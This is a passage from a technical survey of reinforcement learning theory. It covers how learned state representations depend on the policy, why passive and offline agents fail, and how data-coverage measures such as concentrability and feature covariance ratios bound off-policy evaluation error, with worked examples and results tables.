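$$\mathrm{Trace}\left((\Phi^\top P^\pi \Phi)^\top (\Phi^\top P^\pi \Phi)\right)$$

never falls during training, and it is largest when the features span the eigenvectors of $P^\pi$ with the largest absolute eigenvalues. *R2R2* (2026) summarises this by describing self-prediction as implicitly maximising the trace. The proof, however, needs all states to be equally common in the data, the features to start out orthogonal and of unit length, and $P^\pi$ to be symmetric, so that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back. A policy that heads for a goal breaks the symmetry, and the trace can then fall. Even when the assumptions hold, training may stop short of the top eigenvectors, as it does in a two-state example of theirs when the features start near the other eigenvector.

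Le Lan and colleagues studied features that emerge from bootstrapping, where the agent computes its training target from its own estimate for the next state. They assumed that the head adapts fully to each change in the features. When the agent learns the successor representation this way, training can settle only on features whose span stays the same after multiplication by

$$(I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\, \Xi$$

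where $\Xi$ is a diagonal matrix of the states' shares of the data. The policy enters through $P^\pi$ and the data through $\Xi$. When an agent trains on its own current experience, its policy sets both.

If all states are equally common and $P^\pi$ has only real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, the resulting features tend towards the leading eigenvectors. Le Lan and colleagues proved that training is unstable around any other set of eigenvectors, but not that it converges. For example, if a policy cycles through three states, two-dimensional features keep rotating and training never converges.

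Bisimulation starts from the question of which states an agent may safely merge. Two states are bisimilar if an encoder can merge them and still meet the previous section's conditions for a Markov representation, which involve no policy. On-policy bisimulation is easier to learn because it averages over the policy's actions. It defines a distance between states by

$$d^\pi(s,t) = \lvert r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)\rvert + \gamma\, \mathcal{W}\left(P^\pi(\cdot \mid s), P^\pi(\cdot \mid t)\right)$$

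where $r^\pi$ is the expected reward under the policy and $\mathcal{W}$ is the cost of turning one distribution of next states into the other, measured with the same distance $d^\pi$. For the agent that always goes left, the distance between the two rooms is zero, although they are not bisimilar.

Nachum and Yang point out that guarantees for bisimulation often require a small error in every state and for every action, which a small average error over the data cannot ensure. Other guarantees need only a small average error, but they cover only policies that act similarly in states with similar features. These guarantees do not establish whether the features can support an arbitrary target policy.

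### Objectives meant for every policy

Forward-backward representations are an attempt to prepare for all rewards, and hence for all the policies that might be optimal. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two encoders without any reward. The forward encoder $F$ takes a state, an action and a vector $z$, and the backward encoder $B$ takes a state and an action. Training aims for

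$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a') = \frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a')}{\rho(s',a')}, \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

so that each $z$ stands for a policy $\pi_z$, and the two encoders together predict its future visits relative to the data. When a reward becomes known, the agent averages $r(s,a)B(s,a)$ over the data, takes the result as $z$ and follows $\pi_z$. If the equation on the left holds exactly, $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ is the Q-function of $\pi_z$ for this reward. The policy already picks the best action by its own Q-function, so it is optimal.

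This independence from any one policy rests on strong assumptions. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact solution needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, because the table of future visits has full rank. A grid with 100 cells and four moves would need 400 dimensions, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the error in the optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier guarantee that if an approximate solution's error, averaged over the data, is at most $\varepsilon$ from every starting pair, the policy is within $3\varepsilon\lVert r\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal, where $\lVert r\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute reward. But a method with limited dimensions may be unable to make $\varepsilon$ small.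 The agent also treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero.

The definition is also circular, because $F$ determines the policies whose visits it has to predict. Zheng and colleagues found that the usual proof of convergence fails for this loop. Their alternative is tied to the behaviour policy, since it learns only that policy's future visits and then improves on the policy once. It trained more reliably, with errors 100,000 times smaller in small test problems. Across 10 control domains, its return on new rewards, without further training, was 24% higher on average.

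Predicting the next state's features from the current features and the action avoids this loop. The transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the same whoever chose the action, so the target does not depend on the policy. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis by Tang and colleagues to such predictors. In the example, training one encourages features that separate the two rooms, provided the data include some trips through the right doors.

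However, the target is independent of the policy only as long as the features keep the information that matters for the prediction. If the encoder merges states with different outcomes, as with the cart's road and verge, the target depends on the policy again.

| Objective | What the features have to predict | Policy in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Value prediction | Return for one reward | One fixed policy |
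| Successor representation, spectral features | Future visits, or eigenvectors of $P^\pi$ | One fixed policy |
| Self-prediction without actions | Next features | One fixed policy |
| On-policy bisimulation | Average reward and transitions | One fixed policy |
| Forward-backward | Future visits under every $\pi_z$ | A family that the features themselves define |
| Full bisimulation | Reward and transitions for each action | None |
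| Latent prediction with actions | Next features for each action | None, as long as the features keep what the prediction needs |

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, used action-conditional prediction to train features for agents that must handle rewards they have not seen before. They found that the features of different states grew more alike during training, even when the update treated the next state's features as a fixed target and took them from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. They therefore added a penalty that keeps the feature dimensions uncorrelated and equally large over the data. With $L$ as the combined one-step loss and $\lambda$ as the weight of the penalty, they proved that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

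$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{D_\rho(\pi^*,\hat\pi)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{L}{1-\sqrt{L/\lambda}}} + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{act}}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon_{\text{act}}$ measures how far the policy is from choosing the best action by its own estimates, and $D_\rho$ measures how much the occupancies of the optimal and learned policies differ, relative to the data. The proof assumes that rewards and learned values are linear in the features, and that the data include every state-action pair that either policy visits. The training target no longer depends on the policy, but the bound still does, through $D_\rho$. The bound is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $D_\rho = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, it rules nothing out unless the loss is below about 0.0004. For comparison, the feature vectors in the paper's main experiments have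 a squared length of 512.

### Learning from another agent's experience

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested whether data that suffice for one agent suffice for another. They trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games with Double-DQN, a variant of DQN designed to reduce overestimated values. The active agent played the game and filled the replay buffer. The passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order but played only during evaluation. The two networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random initial weights.

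The passive agent generally did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, averaged over the games. They tended to agree on the value of the action that the active agent preferred, but less on the values of the other actions. The active agent rarely takes those other actions, so the buffer contains few examples of them. If the passive agent overrates one, it takes that action during evaluation and ends up in unfamiliar states, but unlike the active agent, it never learns from the result.

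Bootstrapping can worsen the passive agent's failure, but it isn't the main cause. If some of the agent's value estimates are too high, bootstrapping can spread and amplify the error. However, strong overestimation appeared in only about 12 of the 57 games. In a test on four games, training passive agents on targets computed by the active network eliminated the overestimation but narrowed the performance gap only a little. The passive agents still failed in all but the easiest games, such as Pong.

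Another experiment ruled out different starting weights as the cause. The researchers trained an agent normally, froze a copy of it to generate data, and continued to train the original on those data. The learner began with a good policy and received data from that same policy, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the learner only had to predict the returns that the frozen policy actually obtained, which is supervised learning without bootstrapping. The prediction error on the frozen policy's data fell as it should, but the learner's value estimates were wrong for actions that the policy rarely took, and the low average error did not reveal this.

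Further tests varied the data and the training procedure:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| More random actions by the active agent | Much smaller gap |
| Random repetition of actions by the environment | No substantial change |
| Larger replay buffer | Slower decline, but still a large gap |
| 10–20% of data from its own play | Much smaller gap |
| 50% of data from its own play | No gap |
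| More updates on the same data | Worse performance |
| A different optimiser (Adam) | Both agents improve, but the gap stays |

Randomly repeating actions adds noise but no new choices of action, so its failure to help supports the explanation based on rarely taken actions. Extra updates do harm, so too little training cannot be the cause.

The researchers let the passive agent share some of the active agent's layers, which only the active agent could update. The passive agent did better the more layers they shared, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the final linear layer. The batches therefore contained enough information to fit a good linear head on the active agent's features, and the trouble arose when the passive agent also had to learn features. This is the study's most direct evidence about representations, but the result has two possible explanations. The active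 agent's features may be better because its own mistakes helped to shape them, or a linear head may have less freedom to make errors on rare actions. Ostrovski and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and call the evidence indirect.

Their tests of network size are inconclusive. According to the main text, the gap is smaller in wider networks and larger in deeper ones, but the appendix gives the opposite results for both.

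From these results they conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution, unless it has strong regularisation or other built-in constraints. Offline algorithms typically add such constraints, so they usually fall under this exception. Earlier work had also trained agents successfully on all 200 million transitions from a training run, whereas the passive agents had a buffer of one million.

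### Value errors or unfamiliar states

The tandem agents had no protection against actions whose value they overestimated. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) examines what limits offline algorithms that have this protection. Such an algorithm can fail because its value function is wrong, because it turns a good value function into a poor policy, or because the policy acts badly in states it first encounters in deployment.

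To separate the first two causes, one study independently varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy, in 15,488 runs across eight environments. How the policy was obtained from the values often mattered more than how the values were learned. One common method copies actions from the dataset, giving more weight to the better ones. Another adjusts the policy directly towards higher values, with a penalty for departing from the data. The second method did at least as well as the first in 15 of 16 settings. In one simulated walking task, it scored 191 and the first scored 99, with the same value-learning method.

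For the third cause, the study measured the squared difference between the agent's action and a trained expert's on the training data, on held-out data from the same source, and on the states the agent itself reached. Agents trained offline then continued to learn online in six tasks, with 8 random seeds each. In many of the tasks, the error on the agent's own states fell while the other two errors stayed flat. The error on the agent's own states was also the best predictor of performance among the three. The agents had apparently learned about as much as they could on the states in the dataset, and their behaviour on other states held them back.

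The measure has weaknesses. If several different actions are equally good, an agent can be far from the expert and still be right, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The states an agent reaches also change as it improves, so part of the fall in error could come from reaching easier states. But two interventions point the same way. Datasets from noisier experts, which contained worse actions but a wider range of states, generally led to better agents. And performance improved in many tasks when the researchers left the value function as it was and used it to correct the policy's actions during deployment:

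$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

This moves each action a small step in the direction that increases its estimated value. It could help only if the value function was informative in states where the policy was not.

Their most telling result for representations comes from a smaller experiment, in which they trained two agents by behavioural cloning to control a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. One agent received the original state description, and the other received a version in which a continuous, invertible function had transformed the robot's coordinates. Because the function is invertible, both versions contain the same information and neither merges any states. The two agents' errors were nearly identical on both training and held-out data. On the states that the agents themselves reached, however, the agent with the transformed coordinates had a much lower error,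 and it performed much better. A representation can therefore fail under a new policy without any aliasing, because the network extrapolates badly from it, and a test on held-out data will not show the difference.

These results are consistent with value errors causing failures in other algorithms. Park and colleagues chose value-learning methods that avoid estimates for actions outside the dataset, which removes much of the risk of overestimation. They also studied only continuous actions, whereas the tandem experiments used games with a few discrete ones. Despite these differences, both studies found agents that did well on the data distribution but failed on the distribution produced by their own behavior. In 2026, Ni and colleagues still describe this shift as a practical bottleneck.

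### Latent prediction on narrow datasets

If training with actions outside the data makes features worse, a policy-independent objective should do better on narrow datasets. Jajoo and colleagues tested this on six datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. The "medium" datasets come from a partly trained agent, and the "medium-expert" ones add expert demonstrations. They compared their method with forward-backward features and with HILP, which learns features whose distances reflect how long it takes to get from one state to another. For each method, they trained an encoder and then trained policies on top of it, penalising departures from the recorded actions. The table gives the mean normalised return over 10 seeds.

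| Dataset | Forward-backward | HILP | Regularised latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 52.2 | 68.5 | 86.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 39.3 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 54.6 | 68.2 | 77.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 43.8 | 52.2 | 44.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 60.2 | 93.7 | 103.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 43.7 | 56.3 | 83.8 |

Latent prediction had the highest mean on five of the six datasets. Jajoo and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed forward-backward features on all six, but the 1.2-point difference on Hopper medium is too small to be significant with 10 seeds and standard deviations of 13.1 and 6.7. Latent prediction significantly outperformed HILP on three of the datasets.

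The results were closer on datasets from an agent that explored widely. Latent prediction's average return, out of a possible 1,000, was about 60 points higher than that of forward-backward features in three of four domains and 140 points lower in the fourth. This fits the idea that coverage explains the difference, although the two sets of experiments also differ in their tasks and in how the policies were trained.

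Jajoo and colleagues attribute the weakness of the other methods to Bellman backups, the bootstrapped updates in which the policy being learned chooses the next action. On a narrow dataset, that action may never have occurred. To check, they trained encoders with different combinations of the three losses on the medium-expert datasets, with 4 seeds each:

| Losses used to train the encoder | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
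|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity penalty only | 51.4 | 56.1 | 95.1 |
| Bellman only | 64.4 | 59.0 | 89.1 |
| Prediction only | 49.0 | 54.6 | 97.5 |
| Bellman and diversity | 55.5 | 49.9 | 36.9 |
| Prediction and diversity | 88.6 | 75.5 | 101.3 |
| All three | 89.5 | 49.3 | 27.1 |

Adding the Bellman loss to the other two cut the return by about a third in Hopper and by almost three quarters in Walker2d, but made no difference in HalfCheetah. The main text concludes that Bellman backups hurt performance, but the results better fit the appendix's more cautious description of them as inconsistent. The Bellman loss alone did better than prediction alone in two of the three environments. In Walker2d, the Bellman loss and the diversity penalty each gave good results separately but poor ones together, so the damage there comes from the combination. All the losses had equal weight, and a different balance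 might change the outcome.

The Walker2d results also show that a high return can be weak evidence of good features. An encoder trained only to keep its dimensions diverse, with no information about how states follow one another, reached 95.1, close to the best result of 101.3. The penalty for departing from recorded actions may explain this, since a policy that stays near good demonstrations depends less on its features.

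## How data coverage is measured

The passive Atari agents did badly on data that was good enough for the agents that had collected it. A guarantee therefore has to start from a measure of coverage, meaning how well a dataset serves a particular target policy. Theorists use several such measures, and for the same data and policy, one can be infinite while another is close to 1.

### Reweighting whole trajectories

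Importance sampling estimates the return of a target policy $\pi$ from $n$ trajectories that a behaviour policy $\pi_D$ collected. It multiplies each recorded return by how much more likely the target policy was to take that sequence of actions, and then averages:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,G_i, \qquad W_i = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_D(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

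Here $G_i$ is the discounted return of trajectory $i$, $W_i$ is its weight, and $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the method needs no model of the environment and no learned representation. The estimate is correct on average as long as the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action that the target policy might take.

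The trouble is how much the estimate varies around that average. If the ratio at each step is at most $C_{\mathcal A}$, the product can be as large as $C_{\mathcal A}^H$. Jiang and Xie show that, with probability $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor, the error is at most

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathcal A}^{H}}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. Theorists call this exponential growth the curse of horizon.

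The measure is needlessly pessimistic in the earlier example, which has one state, two actions and a random behaviour policy. If the target policy always takes the first action, the ratio is 2 at each step where the recorded action matches and 0 where it doesn't. With $H = 20$, about one trajectory in a million matches at every step and gets a weight of $2^{20}$, while all the others get 0. A dataset of 10,000 trajectories has a 99% chance of containing no such trajectory, which makes the estimated return zero. Yet the same dataset records the first action about 100,000 times, which is more than enough to estimate its average reward and hence the return.

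The product of the ratios over $H$ steps stays bounded if each ratio is within roughly $1/H$ of 1. For example, a ratio of 1.05 at each of 20 steps gives a product of 2.7. Importance sampling therefore suits target policies that barely differ from the behaviour policy. It also suits single-step problems, where companies use it and often make their systems' choices slightly random to keep the data usable.

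### Coverage of state-action pairs

The one-state problem is easy because all trajectories pass through the same state, and methods that learn a Q-function can exploit this. Let $f$ be a learned estimate of $Q^\pi$, and let $J_f(\pi)$ be the return it predicts, the average of $f$ over starting states and the target policy's first action. The Bellman error $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the difference between $f$ and its one-step update.

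To relate the two, follow the target policy and add up the discounted one-step disagreements:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(f(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\Big)$$

The last part of each term cancels the first part of the next, so the sum collapses to $f(s_0,a_0)$ minus the total discounted reward. Averaging over trajectories and applying the definition of occupancy gives an exact identity, known as Bellman error telescoping:

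$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\right]$$

The cart example illustrates the identity. Suppose the encoder merges road and verge, and also ignores the action at the junction, where the expert always turns. Fitting $f$ to the expert's data gives 10 for going straight on either surface and 9 for either action at the junction. The Bellman error is then zero on every state-action pair in that data. For the policy that always goes straight, the Bellman error is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ at the junction and $10 - (0 + 0.9 \times 10) = 1$ on the verge. This policy spends 90% of its discounted time on the verge, so its average Bellman error is 0.9, and dividing by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ gives 9. This equals the full prediction error, since $f$ predicts a return of 9 and the true return is 0.

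A learner can only measure Bellman errors on its data, so the remaining task is to move the average from $d^\pi$ to the data distribution $d^D$. Writing $\varepsilon$ for $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$, Jiang and Xie's derivation runs as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
|J_f(\pi) - J(\pi)| &= \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left|\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\varepsilon]\right| \\
&\le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|\varepsilon| \\
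&\le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\varepsilon^2]} \\
&\le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\varepsilon^2]} \\
&\lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}
\end{aligned}$$

The second line gives up any cancellation between positive and negative errors. The third uses the fact that an average absolute value never exceeds the root-mean-square. The fourth changes the distribution, with the concentrability coefficient

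$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

as the price. This step works because squared errors are never negative, so overweighting some of them by up to $C_\pi$ can multiply their average by at most $C_\pi$. The last line, which holds up to a constant factor, is the accuracy a learner can reach with $n$ independent transitions when it picks $f$ from a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions. It assumes Bellman completeness, meaning that the Bellman update of every candidate is also a candidate. The next section explains why that is a demanding assumption.

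The coefficient is always at least 1, because both distributions sum to 1. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that, for the optimal policy, a value close to 1 means the dataset resembles expert data. In the one-state example, the coefficient is 2 for any policy that always takes the same action, whatever the horizon, compared with $2^{20}$ for importance sampling. Because the coefficient multiplies $1/n$ under a square root, a policy with twice the coefficient needs twice the data for the same accuracy.

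The sample sizes this bound requires are still far from practical. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, $C_\pi = 10$ and a logarithmic term equal to 20, it takes about 200 million transitions, ignoring the constant factor, to guarantee an estimate within 10 of a return that can be at most 100.

The change-of-distribution bound can be exact. In the earlier three-state example, $C_\pi$ is 50, and the squared error rose fifty-fold because all of it was in the state with the largest ratio. When errors are spread more evenly, $C_\pi$ overstates the increase because it is a maximum over all state-action pairs. The average of the squared ratio over the data, $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(d^\pi/d^D)^2]$, can replace $C_\pi$ and is never larger. In the three-state example, it is about 25. This average equals $\chi^2 + 1$, with the same $\chi^2$ as in Nachum and Yang's bound.

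All this depends on different trajectories reaching the same states. When an agent must remember the past, as in the Frozen T-Maze, its state is its whole history. Jiang and Xie note that the occupancy ratio then becomes a ratio of history probabilities, which is the same product of action ratios used in importance sampling, so the curse of horizon comes back.

### Coverage of feature directions

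In large or continuous state spaces, $C_\pi$ is often enormous or infinite, since a new policy will almost always reach some state that is missing from the data. But the derivation applies $C_\pi$ to a single function, the Bellman error, and that function may not be free to take any shape. Suppose the features have $d$ dimensions and both $f$ and its Bellman update are linear in them. The Bellman error is then $\phi(s,a)^\top u$ for some vector $u$, and its mean square is

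$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\varepsilon^2] = u^\top\Sigma_\pi u, \qquad \Sigma_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[\phi\phi^\top\right]$$

with $\Sigma_D$ defined in the same way for the data. These matrices, which theorists call feature covariances although they do not subtract the mean, record how strongly each direction in feature space appears. The largest ratio between them can replace $C_\pi$ in the bound:

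$$C^{\text{sq}}_\pi = \max_{u}\frac{u^\top\Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_D u}$$

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, point out that this ratio never exceeds the density ratio and can be finite when the density ratio is infinite. The data must contain every direction that the target policy uses, but not necessarily the same states.

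A second form is smaller still. The telescoping identity involves only the plain average of the Bellman error, which is $\bar\phi_\pi^\top u$, where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the mean feature vector under the target policy. Going directly from this average to the data, without the second and third lines of the derivation, gives

$$C^{\text{avg}}_\pi = \bar\phi_\pi^\top\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\bar\phi_\pi$$

The data now have to cover only the direction of the mean. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the tightest known coverage measure for estimating a policy's return. This requirement is weaker because errors in different states can cancel, so the guarantee applies only to the return. If the learner also needs the Q-function to be accurate in individual states, for instance to choose actions, it requires something like the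 first form.

For a worked example, let 90% of the data have features $(1,0)$ and the other 10% have features $(0,1)$, so that $\Sigma_D = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.1)$. A target policy that is always at $(0,1)$ has a coefficient of $1/0.1 = 10$ in both forms. A policy that divides its time evenly between the two has $\Sigma_\pi = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 0.5)$. Its first coefficient is the larger of $0.5/0.9$ and $0.5/0.1$, which is 5. Its mean feature vector is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so its second coefficient is

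$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.9} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.1} \approx 2.8$$

If each vector stands for just one state-action pair, these measures equal the previous ones. The 5 is then the ordinary concentrability coefficient, and the 2.8 is the average squared density ratio.

Feature coefficients can be much smaller than the density ratio when states share feature directions. Suppose a policy spends all its time in a state that the data never visit, with features $(0.5, 0.5)$. The density ratio is infinite, but both feature coefficients are about 2.8. If the data show that the value is 10 at $(1,0)$ and 4 at $(0,1)$, a linear value function must be 7 at the new state, so the learner can compute this value without data from that state.

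Other kinds of structure shrink the coefficient in a similar way. For a learner that fits a model of the transitions, Uehara and Sun divide the model's squared error under the target policy by its squared error on the data, and take the largest ratio over all candidate models. In factored environments, where the state consists of separate components, they replace the ratio for the whole state with the largest ratio for any one component. If the two distributions differ by a factor of 2 in each of 20 independent components, the ratio for the whole state is about a million, while the ratio for each component is 2.

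### False coverage from learned features

The coefficient of 2.8 for the unseen state is reliable only if the vector $(0.5, 0.5)$ is accurate. A learned encoder would have had to assign that vector without any data on the state. If it wrongly assigned $(1,0)$ instead, the coefficient would fall to $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$, and coverage would look excellent even though the learner knows nothing about the state.

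| Target policy is always | Density ratio | Covariance ratio | Mean-feature coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At $(0,1)$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half at $(1,0)$, half at $(0,1)$ | 5 | 5 | 2.8 |
| In an unseen state, correctly mapped to $(0.5,0.5)$ | Infinite | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| In an unseen state, wrongly mapped to $(1,0)$ | Infinite | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*The first two rows assume one state-action pair for each feature vector.*

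By these measures, the unseen state with the wrong features is better covered than a state that makes up 10% of the data.

The cart example is more extreme. Let $(1,0)$ stand for going straight on the road and $(0,1)$ for turning at the junction. The expert's data then have covariance $\mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.1)$. The merging encoder also assigns $(1,0)$ to going straight on the verge and $(0,1)$ to going straight at the junction. The policy that always goes straight therefore has the same covariance as the data, so its coefficient is 1 in both forms, as it would be for a policy evaluated on its own data. However, its predicted return is still 9, while its true return is 0.

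The assumption that the Bellman error is linear in the features fails here, because the error is 0 on the road and 1 on the verge even though both have the same feature vector. Feature coverage therefore guarantees extrapolation only if the assumption also holds where there are no data. More expert data would not change any of these numbers.

Uehara and Sun's theory for learned features avoids this problem by defining coverage with the environment's true features, which the learner does not know, instead of the features it has learned. This makes their theorem sound, but nobody can calculate its coverage coefficient from a trained network. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying bounds for linear environments to arbitrary deep-network features can produce misleading confidence.

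### Covering every policy or just one

So far the target policy has been fixed. A learner that wants the best policy could estimate the return of every candidate in a class $\Pi$ and pick the highest. But the highest estimate may be an overestimate for a policy that the data barely cover. Ruling this out requires replacing $C_\pi$ in the bound with $\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C_\pi$. All-policy coverage requires this maximum to be finite, and preferably small.

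This is a strong requirement. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) separately treats the setting where a simulator lets the learner sample transitions from any state and action. The learner can then spread its data uniformly, but *A Tutorial* (2025) observes that the coefficient then depends on the size of the state space and the data requirement becomes enormous.

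In some environments, no dataset can cover every policy well. Consider a tree where each of $H$ steps has $|\mathcal A|$ branches and no two paths meet again. The data must be spread over $|\mathcal A|^H$ final branches, so at least one branch gets no more than a $1/|\mathcal A|^H$ share, and a policy that always reaches that branch has a coefficient of at least $|\mathcal A|^H$. With two actions and 20 steps, this is again about a million. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term coverability for the smallest value of $\max_\pi C_\pi$ that any data distribution could achieve. Coverability depends on the environment and the policy class, so it can be small even when a particular dataset is bad. In the one-state example it is 2. In low-rank MDPs, where transitions factor through $d$-dimensional features, it is at most $|\mathcal A|d$, regardless of the number of states.

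Feature coverage can also be required for all policies at once, by requiring the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_D$ to be well above zero. If no feature vector is longer than 1, then $C^{\text{sq}}_\pi$ is at most the inverse of that eigenvalue for every policy. In the worked example this bound is 10, and the policy that stays at $(0,1)$ reaches it. The condition depends on the scale of the features, since halving them all divides the eigenvalue by four without changing the data. If each of $N$ state-action pairs has its own feature dimension, the eigenvalue cannot exceed $1/N$.

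Single-policy coverage requires $C_\pi$ to be small for only one good comparator policy, often the optimal one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes coverage of the optimal policy as a much weaker assumption than all-policy coverage. Expert demonstrations can satisfy this weaker assumption even though they don't cover most other policies.

A learner needs pessimism when the data cover only some actions well. For example, suppose a learner must choose between two actions with rewards between 0 and 1. The data contain 10,000 trials of the first action, with an average of 0.8, and three trials of the second, with an average of 1. A learner that picks the higher average chooses the second action on almost no evidence. A pessimistic learner compares lower confidence limits instead. With 95% confidence for each action, these are about 0.79 and 0.22, so it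 picks the first. If both limits hold, the most it can lose relative to either action is the gap between that action's true mean and its lower limit. This gap is small for an action that the data cover well, so the learner can't do much worse than such an action, though it misses out if the second action is really better.

In problems with many steps, the obvious penalty would be the error bound itself, but that contains the unknown $C_\pi$. Jiang and Xie describe a way around this. For each policy, the learner keeps every candidate function whose Bellman error on the data is small enough to be due to chance, and then takes the lowest return that any of them predicts. Where the data are silent, some surviving function will predict a low value. The policy with the highest such worst case satisfies

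$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for any comparator $\pi_{\text{cp}}$ in the class, under assumptions about the candidate functions. Feature coverage can again replace the density ratio. The comparator need not be optimal, which is useful when the data cover only a decent policy.

This works as intended when each of the cart's state-action pairs has a separate value. The expert's data do not constrain the value of going straight at the junction, so the worst case for the policy that always goes straight is 0, compared with 9 for the expert. But with the merging encoder, the data determine both feature weights. The only function consistent with the data predicts 9 for both policies, so the learner has no basis for preferring the expert.

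The same weakness affects a simpler form of pessimism, which subtracts from each estimate a penalty proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\phi(s,a)^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}\phi(s,a)}{n}}$$

In the worked example, the wrongly mapped state is absent from the data, yet its penalty is only a third of that for the state at $(0,1)$, which the data contain. A common heuristic in deep reinforcement learning is to compute this penalty from a network's last-layer features. Jiang and Xie point out that doing so breaks the theoretical guarantee.

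### Which measures can be estimated

Some measures of data coverage depend only on the data, but others also depend on which states the target policy visits, and estimating that is part of the original problem.

| Quantity | What is needed to compute it |
|---|---|
| Action ratios along recorded trajectories | The behaviour policy's action probabilities, recorded or estimated |
| $\Sigma_D$ and its smallest eigenvalue | The data and the features |
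| $C_\pi$ | The target policy's occupancy, which depends on the unknown transitions |
| $C^{\text{sq}}_\pi$ and $C^{\text{avg}}_\pi$ | The target policy's feature covariance or mean, which depend on its occupancy |
| All-policy concentrability | The occupancies of all candidate policies |
| Coverability | The transitions of the environment |

Single-step problems are an exception. There the ratio for an action that the target policy always takes is one over that action's share of the data. With more steps, a learner can try to estimate the density ratio $w = d^\pi/d^D$ without running the target policy. Every visit to a state-action pair is either the start of a run or the successor of an earlier visit, so the true ratio satisfies

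$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}[g(s_0,a_0)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[w(s,a)\,g(s',a')] = \mathbb{E}_{D}[w(s,a)\,g(s,a)]$$

for every test function $g$, with $a'$ drawn from the target policy. A learner can search for a $w$ that makes the two sides agree on recorded transitions. This requires a class of functions rich enough to contain the ratio. Where the data lack a pair that the target policy visits, there is no finite ratio to find, though Jiang and Xie cite a method that estimates a clipped version.

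In the cart example, such a test can expose the missing data. Let $g$ be 1 for going straight at the junction and 0 otherwise. For the policy that always goes straight, the left side is at least 0.1, but the right side is 0 for every choice of $w$ because the expert never went straight there. If the test functions have to be linear in the merged features, this $g$ is excluded, and $w = 1$ satisfies the equation exactly. The policy then appears to visit the same pairs as the data, in the same proportions.

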